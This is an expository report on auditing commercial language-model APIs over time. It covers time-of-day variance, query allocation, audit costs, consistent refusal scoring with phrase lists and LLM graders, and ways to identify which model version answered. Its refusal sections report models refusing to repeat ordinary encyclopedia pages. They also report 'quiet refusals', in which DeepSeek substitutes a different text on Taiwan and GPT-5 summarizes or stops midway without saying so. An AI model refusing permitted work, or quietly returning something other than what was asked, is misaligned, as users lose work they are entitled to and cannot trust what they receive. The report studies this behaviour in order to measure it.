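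Daily results are easy to overinterpret. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 100 everyday tests once a day on models from seven companies. In a trial in late July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores seemed to fall within days, and on July 29 OpenAI reported that it had changed the model. But in the second half of August, the three best models repeatedly swapped ranks. With about 100 tests, one more wrong answer lowers a model's score by about one percentage point, so closely matched models can swap ranks by chance.

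The time of day may matter too. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), Tschisgale and Wulff gave a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score showed no lasting rise or fall over the three months. But repeating patterns accounted for about 20 percent of the variance in the three-hourly averages, with a gap of 14 points on a 100-point scale between the highest and lowest values. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computing power when servers are busy, for example by using a compressed version of the model.

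The evidence for this is limited because the study used one problem and one model and did not measure server load. The analysis also did not find a cycle of exactly 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute this to a daily pattern that differs between weekdays and weekends. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in the same snapshot between June and December 2025, but their comparison of consecutive 24-hour windows would average out most of a daily cycle.

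Still, a 14-point swing would be nearly three times the standard error in the example with twenty repeats. An auditor who compared results from a Tuesday morning with results from a Saturday night could easily mistake the swing for a change of model. Running every round at the same hour prevents this but measures the system only at that hour. It is safer to spread the repeats over the day and the week and use the same timetable in every round.

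Auditors may limit their queries to certain hours to save money. Dai and colleagues sent AI Watchman's DeepSeek queries between 16:30 and 00:30 UTC, when DeepSeek charged less. Using the same hours each time makes the rounds comparable, but the results may not represent the service at busier times.

A large round can take days. AI Watchman's took about ten, so Dai and colleagues originally ran it every two weeks. If the provider changes the model partway through a round, the old version answers some of the questions and the new version answers the rest. If the auditor sends the questions topic by topic, the change will seem to affect only the later topics. Shuffling the questions prevents this. AI Watchman also dates each answer by the day its batch finished. Recording the time of each request and answer, where the API allows it, would let an auditor date a change more precisely.

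### Asking more about the uncertain questions

Giving every question the same number of repeats wastes queries on those that always get the same answer. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) developed a more efficient way to allocate queries. They studied commercial APIs that recognize speech, classify the emotion in a face or detect whether a review is positive. Between spring 2020 and spring 2021, accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 combinations of API and dataset they tested.

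An auditor may want to know which errors have become more common, as well as how many there are. IBM's speech recognition, for instance, lost 7 points of accuracy on one set of spoken digits, partly because it had begun to transcribe "four" as "five". A confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predicted ones, shows such shifts, but filling it in accurately takes many paid queries.

Their algorithm, MASA, first sorts the data into groups by true label and by difficulty, which it estimates with a cheap open-source model. The best number of queries for group *g* is:

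*N_g = N × w_gσ_g / Σ(wσ)*

Here *N* is the total number of queries, *w_g* is the group's share of the data, and *σ_g* measures how much the API's predictions vary within the group. Nobody knows *σ_g* in advance, so MASA begins with two queries per group. It then sends each new query to the group where one more answer should reduce the error most, with a bonus for groups that have had few queries. It updates its estimates after every answer.

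In the 12 cases with a clear change, MASA needed 51 to 94 percent fewer queries than ordinary random sampling to reach the same accuracy. For Google's speech recognition on one dataset, it needed about 1,100 queries instead of 18,500. The method assumes that the auditor already has an accurate confusion matrix from the earlier period. It needs a small set of possible labels, so it can handle refusals and multiple-choice answers but not free text directly.

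The same principle applies to repeats. For example, a model might refuse 90 percent of a panel's questions 1 percent of the time each, and the other 10 percent half the time. The formula then gives each borderline question five times as many repeats as a stable one. The auditor needs 43 percent fewer queries to measure the panel's average refusal rate as precisely as with equal repeats.

However, taking this too far would make the audit less useful, because a new policy may first affect questions the model has always answered. The two pages behind GPT-5's rise in abortion refusals were of this kind. Every question should therefore get at least one repeat in each round, which is enough to show a switch from never refusing to always refusing. When an auditor repeats a question because of an unusual result, they should use the new answers to estimate the size of the change, because they chose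 the original ones for being unusual.

### What an audit costs

For an API audit, the yearly fee for one model is:

*rounds × questions × repeats × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)*

Each AI Watchman round used about 18.8 million input tokens and a similar order of magnitude of output tokens. A round cost Dai and colleagues about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, even with discounts from both companies. The table compares these costs with those of other projects. DailyBench, which Chauvin and colleagues describe as an earlier attempt at continuous monitoring, stopped after 40 days because of its cost. Chauvin and colleagues also estimated the price of putting 100 algebra questions to GPT-4.1 every hour.

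| Project | Design | Reported cost | Cost over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watchman | 3,121 long pages, three models, one repeat | $215–275 a round | $11,180–14,300 if weekly |
| DailyBench | General benchmark, five models, four times a day | $5 a day | About $1,800 |
| GardenBench | About 100 tests, models from seven companies, daily | Under $50 a run | Under $18,250 |
| Hourly algebra test | 100 multiple-choice questions, one model | n/a | $332 |

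These figures exclude staff time. DailyBench stopped after spending only about $200, so even small costs can end an audit that has no ongoing funding.

AI Watchman is expensive largely because the models have to read and copy out whole encyclopedia articles. Short questions cost far less. Chauvin and colleagues assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At those prices, a weekly audit of 400 questions with ten repeats would cost about $780 a year for one model, if a question has 50 tokens and an answer 300. (Asking for a single token every hour, which can reveal a change in the model but not in its opinions, costs 14 cents a year.)

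The total cost is proportional to the price per token. But newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers usually charge for it. If each answer in this example came with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the yearly cost would rise to about $5,800, and prices would have to fall by almost 90 percent to offset the increase. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of benchmarking the most advanced models is growing by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. An auditor cannot switch to a cheaper model, because the audit has to test the one that people use.

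Dai and colleagues warn that repeating AI Watchman's tests often enough to put error margins on its results could raise its cost a hundredfold, to more than $1 million a year. Running everything twenty times would cost between $224,000 and $286,000 a year. Repeating only the tests whose results vary would cost much less. GPT-4.1 switched between refusing and answering on 173 pages. If those pages are of average length, testing them twenty times and all the others once would cost about $113 per round, compared with $55 for testing every page once and $1,100 for testing every page twenty times.

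## How are answers scored the same way over many months?

A trend in an audit's results, such as a rising refusal rate, can come from the scoring instead of the system. This can happen if an auditor changes the scoring rule partway through, or if the rule stays the same but the model starts to phrase or format its answers differently.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), by three of the researchers behind MASA. The paper compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions as snapshots, so the researchers could test them side by side.

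The first version of the paper covered four tasks: recognizing prime numbers, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 correctly labeled 97.6 percent of 500 prime numbers in March and only 2.4 percent in June. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had become worse, and Futurism's *Model Behavior* presented the study as confirmation.

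Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said "prime" would get a perfect score without doing any arithmetic. They then tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, leaving out easy ones with a factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-4 seemed to have been guessing all along and to have changed only its usual guess.

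Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers, chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. On the combined set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June. A model that always answered "composite" would score about the same as GPT-4 did in June. The March score could be matched by looking only at the last digit. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in that range are divisible by 2 or 5, so someone who called those composite and all the rest prime would also score about 84 percent. The paper's examples fit this pattern. GPT-4 correctly said that 16,450 and 9,175 are not prime, but wrongly said that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. A few examples can't prove that GPT-4 relied on last digits, but its 84 percent is weak evidence that it could test for primes.

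The code task had a different problem. The researchers gave the models 50 recent "easy" exercises from the programming site LeetCode, asked for code only, and sent each answer unedited to the site's automatic judge. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June. The June version had put its code between triple backticks, which format code in chat windows but stop it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test had counted an attempt to be helpful as a failure. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the extra text, the June version passed 70 percent and the March version still passed 52. GPT-4's pass rate on the same answers therefore fell 42 points or rose 18, depending on the scoring rule.

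Both scoring rules are useful, and an audit can report both results. A developer whose software ran GPT-4's output directly would have seen that software break in June, while someone who wanted to know whether GPT-4 could still program needed the score for the cleaned-up output.

The final version of the paper, from October 2023, has eight tasks. The table shows scores without any clean-up, in percent.

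| Task | Questions | What counts | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 1,000 | Correct answer | 84 → 51 | 50 → 76 |
| Counting "happy numbers", defined by sums of squared digits | 500 | Correct answer | 84 → 35 | 31 → 48 |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Direct answer | 21 → 5 | 2 → 8 |
| Opinion survey | 1,506 | Any opinion given | 98 → 22 | 94 → 97 |
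| Writing code | 50 | Unedited answer passes | 52 → 10 | 22 → 2 |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | 7,405 | Exact match | 1 → 38 | 23 → 14 |
| US medical licensing exam | 340 | Correct answer | 87 → 82 | 54 → 55 |
| Visual puzzles | 467 | Exact match | 25 → 27 | 11 → 14 |

Formatting also affected some other results. GPT-4's apparent improvement on the Wikipedia questions came partly from its low score in March, when it sometimes found the right answer but did not put it in the form the search software required. In a separate instruction-following test, the researchers asked for "yes or no" in square brackets. GPT-4's score fell from 99.5 to 0.5 percent, largely because the June version wrote "[Yes]" instead of "[yes]".

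Some changes are much harder to explain by scoring. On the prime-number task, the June version of GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer length fell from 638 characters to 4. It also stopped giving opinions on most survey questions. GPT-3.5 kept answering the survey, but 27 percent of its opinions changed between March and June, compared with 3 to 7 percent when the researchers ran the same version twice.

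Narayanan and Kapoor accept that GPT-4's behavior changed but see no evidence that it lost any capability, meaning what it can do when given a suitable prompt. They argue that models gain their capabilities mainly in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat often, while companies regularly adjust behavior through cheaper fine-tuning. This argument is weaker for an alias, because the provider can point it at a newly trained model. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their argument is little comfort to users whose prompts have stopped working.

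### How AI Watchman counts refusals

Chen, Zaharia and Zou read every answer to their 100 sensitive questions, because they found it hard to recognize a direct answer automatically. AI Watchman collects thousands of answers per round, so it needs software to do this.

Dai and colleagues read the first three sentences of the answers in each model's first round, picked out the refusals, and listed phrases that appeared in them, such as "I can't comply with" or "beyond my current scope". The software counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase on that model's list. Each list catches every refusal the researchers found in the first round, but the phrases came from that same round, so this is weak evidence that the list will catch refusals in later rounds. The software can also count an answer as a refusal when it isn't one. For example, if a Wikipedia page quotes someone saying "I'm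 sorry, but", GPT-4.1 could repeat the page perfectly and still be marked as refusing.

Some refusals arrive as error codes. GPT-5 sometimes returns error 400 with a message that OpenAI has limited access to the content "for safety reasons", although OpenAI's API documentation does not list this error. DeepSeek returns the same code with the message "Content Exists Risk". A script that discards every error as a technical fault would miss these refusals.

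The lists also go out of date. When GPT-5 came out, Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new one. A change in wording can look like a change in how often a model refuses. In one test in the 2023 study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 sensitive questions and told it not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model". It avoided both phrases in 74 percent of its answers in March but only 19 percent in June. Searching for those phrases would have shown refusals rising from 26 to 81 percent, even if GPT-4 had declined every question in both months.

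AI Watchman uses separate phrase lists to detect refusals "due to length", with 38 entries for GPT-4.1 and four for GPT-5. If an answer matches, it shortens the text and tries again, and it counts a refusal only if the second attempt also fails. This treats the two models differently, because a GPT-4.1 refusal that calls the text "extremely long" leads to a second attempt, while a GPT-5 refusal with the same words may not.

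Dai and colleagues introduced this second attempt on August 15, 2025, so earlier and later rounds follow different procedures. If every second attempt had succeeded, GPT-4.1's 166 first-round refusals would have fallen to 63 without any change in the model, but many second attempts failed.

One of AI Watchman's charts approximates ChatGPT by using GPT-4.1's results for July and GPT-5's from August onward. It shows a large drop in refusals, but the new model and the new procedure arrived at almost the same time. (GPT-5 also refused less than GPT-4.1 in rounds that used the new procedure for both, so the procedure cannot explain the whole drop.)

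An incomplete round can also create a false trend. On August 14, DeepSeek refused 96 of 3,774 English entries, or 2.5 percent. The next round had only 1,480 entries, and DeepSeek refused 69 of them, or 4.7 percent. The rate nearly doubled, yet only seven English pages switched between refusal and answer at any point in the study. The rate probably rose because the missing entries were mostly ones that DeepSeek would have answered. Comparing only the entries present in both rounds would avoid this.

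The largest gap in what AI Watchman measures is probably quiet refusals, in which a model doesn't do what was asked but doesn't openly refuse either. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek has instead produced one calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 may offer a summary, leave out the graphic parts, or start repeating and stop midway. Dai and colleagues describe these cases but don't count them in the refusal rate. When they gave GPT-4.1 the page "Abortion" 100 times, it openly refused 88 times and quietly refused the other 12. The refusal rate for that page would therefore be 88 percent, even though GPT-4.1 never repeated it.

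This matters more as companies move away from open refusals. OpenAI now trains its models toward "safe completions", which give a limited answer instead of declining. A falling refusal rate could mean that a model has become more willing to answer, or only that it refuses less openly. Dai and colleagues built classifiers to find quiet refusals, but decided that the benefit did not justify reviewing hundreds of answers by hand. A simpler option for this task is to have software use the input text as an answer key and measure how much of it appears in the output, whatever words the model uses to refuse.

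### When another model does the scoring

Most audits use open questions, which have no answer key. Auditors can use a classifier trained to recognize refusals, or ask a general LLM to grade each answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared WildGuard, an open classifier, and phrase matching with the judgments of three human readers. WildGuard agreed with the readers' consensus on 96.3 percent of answers, and phrase matching agreed on 90 percent. The readers disagreed with each other about some answers, such as those that gave only partial help.

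*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) scores answers by phrase matching, partly because other researchers can reproduce the result exactly, which is harder when a company's proprietary model does the scoring.

A small error in a grader can matter a great deal when refusals are rare. Let *p* be the true refusal rate. The grader's sensitivity, *q₁*, is the share of refusals it flags, and its specificity, *q₀*, is the share of other answers it correctly leaves alone. The auditor will then measure, on average:

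*measured rate = q₁p + (1 − q₀)(1 − p)*

Suppose a model refuses 3 percent of questions, and the grader has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. The measured rate is 3.8 percent. If an update to the grader lowers its specificity to 97 percent, the measured rate rises to 5.8 percent. The audit would show refusals increasing by half, although the model had not changed.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating *q₁* and *q₀* from answers that both people and the grader have scored. The auditor can then solve for the true rate:

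*p = (measured rate + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)*

This correction adds uncertainty because the auditor estimates *q₁* and *q₀* from a sample. The margin of error has to include this uncertainty.

Using a fixed version of the grader reduces the risk of an unnoticed update, but its verdicts can still vary between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) used fixed versions of four models on Google's cloud platform, at a temperature of zero, to judge which of two answers was better, ten times per pair. Two runs of the same grader disagreed on between 0.13 and about 10 percent of verdicts, depending on the grader. With the main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, these disagreements mostly averaged out, and the same models stayed in the top five in every run. Ayyagari recommends running a grader at least five times. Deciding whether an answer is a refusal is probably easier than choosing the better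 of two answers, so runs may disagree less in a refusal audit.

Moving to a new version of the grader can change how models rank. When Ayyagari replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, about 5 of 45 pairs of models swapped places. Auditors sometimes have to switch because the old version is no longer available. During the study, Google's platform stopped offering an older version of Gemini that Ayyagari had planned to use.

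If scores fall, the auditor needs to know whether the system or the grader has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tests a method for telling which. Before monitoring begins, people score a set of old answers, which Li calls anchors. The current grader then keeps rescoring the anchors alongside the new answers. Because the anchors and their human scores never change, a lasting shift in the grader's scores for them must come from the grader.

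Li tried this with a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, and one anchor check for every five new answers, the method detected the switch in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors, checked a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each. A small set of anchors can therefore miss a change large enough to distort a trend. Changing the grading instructions can shift scores even more. When Li told the same grader to be stricter, average scores fell by up to 0.15 for chatbot answers and 0.23 for summaries.

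The grader can also become less accurate without changing. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that graders trained on older models' answers did worse on answers from newer, stronger models. *PromptOps* (2026) describes the same problem when users' behavior or the kinds of cases change. Anchors cannot reveal this, because they are old answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a grader makes the same errors on two different models. When the models are close in quality, even a modest difference in those errors can make the worse one look better. In a continuous audit, the two models may be last month's version and this month's.

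### How to keep scores comparable

These problems suggest a procedure in four steps.

1. Keep every raw output. This includes error messages, partial answers and the first attempt when the software tries again, along with the exact prompt and the time. A table of refusal rates is useless to someone who later wants to define refusal differently.

2. Freeze the scorer. The auditor saves the phrase list or the grader's version, its instructions and settings, and any code that cleans up the answers. An open model that the auditor runs on their own computers is safer than a commercial one, because no provider can change or withdraw it.

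3. Rescore the whole archive whenever the scorer changes. The auditor publishes the old and new results for the same rounds, so that readers can see how much of a trend comes from the scoring. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* offers some support for this approach, since graders trained on newer answers did about as well on older ones.

4. Have people label some answers from every round. They should not know the date of an answer or how the scorer classified it. Their labels show whether the scorer still works on the model's current style, while a fixed set of anchors shows whether the scorer itself has changed.

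Rescoring is cheap compared with collecting the answers. At Li's reported cost per answer, regrading a year of weekly rounds of 4,000 answers each would cost about $325 with the stronger of two graders and $41 with the cheaper one. Applying a new phrase list costs almost nothing.

But rescoring cannot recover answers that the auditor never collected. AI Watchman cannot apply its new length rule to the rounds before August 15, because it did not send the shortened texts then. It could instead apply the old rule to the later rounds by counting only first attempts, if Dai and colleagues kept them.

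Labeling by hand takes the most work, and a simple random sample is inefficient when refusals are rare. At a refusal rate of 3 percent, 200 random answers would contain only about six refusals. It is better to sample separately from the answers that the scorer flagged and those it did not, then weight the results by the size of each group. The unflagged sample is needed to estimate how many refusals the scorer missed. If a scorer flags 120 of 4,000 answers, and people find three refusals in a sample of 300 unflagged answers, the scorer probably missed about 40 in that round. The readers may also become stricter or more lenient over the years, so each batch should include some answers from earlier rounds to label again.

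## How does an auditor know which model version answered?

An auditor cannot see which model is running behind a commercial service. Each answer comes with a model name and sometimes a few other labels, and the auditor has to match these against what the provider has published about its releases.

### What a model name guarantees

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for a model released in September 2026, describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version so that performance and behavior stay consistent. In a 2023 blog post, quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI said it offers snapshots because a new version can be worse at some tasks even when most measurements have improved. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's names are stable. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints in 2025 and detected no changes.

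A model's name does not always show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07 is a snapshot and gpt-5 is its alias, but the only snapshot of GPT-6 Astra is gpt-6-astra, which has no date. Anthropic's names vary too. Wang and colleagues' comparison of APIs and chat products used both claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 and the undated claude-sonnet-4-6. An auditor therefore has to check the documentation for each model.

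Even the documentation can be confusing. OpenAI's *Changelog* calls chat-latest a "snapshot", although OpenAI regularly changes the model behind the name. OpenAI released chat-latest on May 5, 2026, and updated the model on May 28, June 24, August 6 and October 7. The description also changed, from the newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT in June to the newest model for Plus and Pro subscribers in August. An audit that used this name throughout would have changed both the model it tested and the users it represented.

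A provider can also repoint a model name in the middle of a study. Wang and colleagues collected their data between March 6 and May 24, 2026, and used gpt-5.3-chat-latest as one of their model names. OpenAI pointed that name at a newer model on March 16, so some of their answers may have come from a different version. They sent each question to the API and the chat product within seconds of each other, which reduces the risk to their main comparison but not to comparisons between repeats made weeks apart.

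An alias does not necessarily point to the newest version. A table in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* shows gpt-4o pointing to a snapshot from August 2024, although OpenAI released a newer one that November. According to a post in *More detailed information about models*, the API's list of models does not show where aliases point, so developers compile such tables by hand.

Some model names keep working after the model is shut down. *AI Model Tracker*, an online log of releases, reports that Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026 and redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A script using the old name would then have collected answers from the new model. How long a version stays available also depends on the host. Microsoft's *model retirements* page scheduled automatic upgrades of standard deployments of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to begin on March 9,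 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed the same snapshot as available on OpenAI's own API until October 23.

Except where there are safety or compliance concerns, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialized variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. It gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5, which has a shutdown date of December 11, 2026, but only three months' for GPT-4.1, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. The list of models in OpenAI's API has an optional field for the shutdown date, so an auditor's script can check it before every round.

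### What the name leaves out

OpenAI has announced several changes that left a model's name the same. On February 3, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, new serving software made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster without changing its weights. On September 25, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to run their evaluations again. The bug would have affected the results of any auditor who tested the two models with images in the three days after their release.

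The name does not identify the system prompt either. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* lists an optional "system fingerprint" that represents the backend configuration. A new fingerprint is a good reason to check whether the answers have changed. But OpenAI does not specify which changes produce a new fingerprint, so an unchanged one does not prove that the filters or software are the same.

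Default settings can also differ between versions. OpenAI lets developers choose how much a model reasons before it answers. If they leave the setting blank, GPT-5 uses medium effort, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning and GPT-5.5 uses medium effort. An auditor who relied on the defaults would have changed the reasoning effort along with the model at each replacement. Auditors can avoid this by setting the same effort explicitly when both models support it, but GPT-6 Astra cannot turn reasoning off and does not accept a custom temperature.

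### What to log with each answer

Storage is cheap, so an auditor should save the entire response, including fields that seem useless at the time, to avoid gaps like Facchini's missing model name. The table lists the most important records to keep besides the exact prompt and answer.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Model name requested and model name returned | An alias that has moved |
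| Provider, host, region and account | Different versions or retirement dates on different services |
| Request ID, time sent and time received | Whether the answer came before or after an update |
| Every setting, including those left at the default | A difference in settings that looks like a difference between models |
| System fingerprint, if there is one | A change in the serving system |
| Service tier actually used | Processing that differs from what the auditor requested |
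| Finish reason and any error message | A filter that removed content, or an answer that reached the length limit |
| Number of reasoning tokens | A change in how much the model reasons |
| For a chat product: the model label on screen, the subscription and the app version | A new model, or a release that has reached only some accounts |

The auditor can then compare the log with release notes, retirement notices, published system prompts and the labels in the product. These records have gaps, and Wang and colleagues warn that publicly circulated system prompts may be incomplete or out of date. Providers also edit their pages, so the auditor should save a dated copy in every round. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol.

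The auditor's archive should not depend on the provider. For example, OpenAI scheduled Evals, its platform for running and storing tests, to shut down on November 30, 2026.

When a model's name does not identify its version, an auditor can sometimes identify it by comparing its answers with older ones. Dai and colleagues did this to date the model behind text-moderation-latest, an OpenAI filter that scores text for harmful content. They sent it inputs from an earlier study, got matching outputs, and so labeled its results "July 2024", the date of the earlier data. This works well for a filter that returns nearly the same scores every time, but a chatbot's answers vary, so the auditor would need a statistical test to compare them.

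### Drift and jumps

Results can drift while a model's name stays the same, or jump when a new model replaces an old one. Drift in a snapshot suggests that the provider has changed the model, or something around it, without changing the name. A jump is unsurprising, and the auditor mainly wants to know how large it is.

A chart that always shows the newest model mixes drift with jumps. Suppose an auditor tests old model *A* in rounds 0 and 1, and new model *B* in rounds 1 and 2. The total change in the refusal rate is:

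*B₂ − A₀ = (A₁ − A₀) + (B₁ − A₁) + (B₂ − B₁)*

The first and last brackets are drift, and the middle one is the jump. If the old model's refusal rate rises from 3.5 to 3.9 percent and the new model's rises from 1.2 to 1.6 percent, the chart shows a fall from 3.5 to 1.6 percent, even though both models have started to refuse more. The auditor can see this only because both models answered the same questions in round 1.

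AI Watchman has such an overlap, because Dai and colleagues continued to test GPT-4.1 after they added GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent, a drop of 2.7 percentage points. But most of GPT-4.1's refusals were due to length. Without those refusals, the rates are about 1.2 and 1.1 percent. These adjusted rates are approximate, partly because AI Watchman's length rule differs between the two models. GPT-5 was much more willing to copy out long articles, but the overall rates are weak evidence that it was more willing to write about social issues.

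The change also differs between topics. On topics that are sensitive in China, the refusal rate fell from 4.9 percent with GPT-4.1 to 0.4 percent with GPT-5. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American political figures, a category that is not among the three GPT-5 refused most often.

The measured difference between two models can also change within weeks. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not rise. The difference grew by at least 40 points, although neither model had replaced the other. Some of that may be chance, since there were only ten pages per topic and one repeat. An overlap of several rounds is safer than one, because it shows whether the jump is stable and makes the estimate more precise. In the earlier example of ten borderline questions with twenty repeats each, the standard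 error of the jump is 5 points with one overlapping round and 2.5 with four.

Auditors can show the change more clearly by drawing a separate, overlapping line for each model and reporting the jump as its own number than by joining the results into one continuous line. To join them, they can add the jump back to the new model's rates or multiply those rates by the ratio between the models. If GPT-5's rate later rose to 1.6 percent, adding 2.7 points would give 4.3 percent and multiplying by 3.9/1.2 would give 5.2 percent, but no user would have experienced either rate.

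Every replacement also makes long-term drift harder to measure. An audit that always tested OpenAI's most capable general model would have moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra between March and September 2026. With three replacements, the total drift is the sum of four separately measured changes. If each change has a standard error of 5 points, the total has a standard error of 10 points.

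### When the old model disappears first

If the provider retires the old model before the new one joins the audit, the auditor can compare only the old model's last result with the new model's first. The difference could be a jump between the models, drift in the weeks between the two results, or both. The auditor also cannot put new questions to the old model. For example, AI Watchman cannot add a topic on the 2026 midterms after January 14, 2027 to see how GPT-4.1 would have handled it.

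An alias has the same problem even if the auditor never misses a round, because it points to only one version at a time. An overlap is possible only if the provider also offers the old and new versions under separate names. An auditor can test the alias to track what its users get, and test a snapshot as a control. If answers change under the alias but not the snapshot, the provider has probably pointed the alias to a different version. If both change at once, the cause is more likely a shared filter, the serving software or the auditor's own script.

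A larger final round is worth running before a shutdown, with more repeats and some questions from outside the regular panel. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after the shutdown date, but few outside auditors could count on that.

A company can remove a model from its chat product long before removing it from its API. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with no change to the API at that time. Since then, auditors have been able to use API tests of these models to study software built on them and as a baseline for newer models, but not to determine what ChatGPT users see.

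### One name, several models

The examples so far assume that each name refers to one model at a time. But OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

If a router sends a share *a* of the requests to a second model, the measured refusal rate is:

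*measured rate = (1 − a) × r₁ + a × r₂*

Here *r₁* and *r₂* are the two models' refusal rates on the requests they receive. Suppose the main model refuses 2 percent and the second model refuses 10 percent. If the share of requests going to the second model rises from 5 to 25 percent, the measured rate rises from 2.4 to 4 percent, even though neither model has changed.

Safeguard routing is especially a problem for audits of sensitive topics, because the questions most likely to trigger a safeguard are often the ones the auditor cares about. A comparison between medicine and sport might actually compare two models. Repeats of one question can also go to different models, and an auditor might notice that the answers fall into two groups with different lengths, styles or response times. Even with their matched accounts, Wang and colleagues could not rule out hidden experiments by the provider.

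Sometimes the response shows how a request was treated. OpenAI has special access programs for cybersecurity work, and with some models, an organization without approval automatically gets standard access instead. The API records this fallback as "null", an empty value, so a script that discards empty fields would lose the evidence.

### Describing what an update changed

Even when an auditor knows exactly when a model was replaced, the provider may not explain what is different. OpenAI announces that chat-latest has changed but does not say which answers users should expect to change.

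In *Model ChangeLists* (2024), Eyuboglu and colleagues proposed a more useful notice that would list the groups of inputs on which a model had become better or worse. They studied updates to commercial prediction APIs and found that a model could improve overall while getting worse on particular groups.

An auditor with an overlap between the old and new models can produce a simple list of this kind by comparing their answers question by question. For refusals, the list would show which questions only the old model refused and which only the new one did, grouped by topic. The average refusal rate does not show these differences. Two models could each refuse 40 of AI Watchman's 3,121 pages, a rate of 1.3 percent, without refusing any of the same pages.

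## How can a silent change in the served model be detected?

An auditor can list what an update changed if both the old and new versions of the model are still available. After a silent change, the model's name stays the same and there is no announcement, so the auditor first has to work out from the answers whether the model has changed.

OpenAI's system fingerprint, a label for the backend configuration, changes too often for an auditor to investigate every new one. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 fingerprints from six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, using the same prompt, account and settings each time. The steadiest name, a GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the alias gpt-4.1 returned 223. For every name, the most common fingerprint came with fewer than one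 in five answers.

The fingerprints are more useful for finding out which snapshot an alias points to. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. But OpenAI has marked the fingerprint field as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API, so auditors need tests that rely on the model's outputs.

### Stating the problem

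Let *P(y | x)* be the probability that the system gives answer *y* to prompt *x* on the first date, and *Q(y | x)* the same probability on the second date. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed:

*H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every tested prompt x and every answer y*

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) put the problem in this form in *Model Equality Testing*. A good test rarely gives a false alarm and has high power, meaning that it usually rejects *H₀* when *H₀* is false. *H₀* is only that *P* and *Q* match on the test's prompts, so even if it is true, the two may differ on other prompts. A test may also fail to reject a false *H₀* because it used too few answers.

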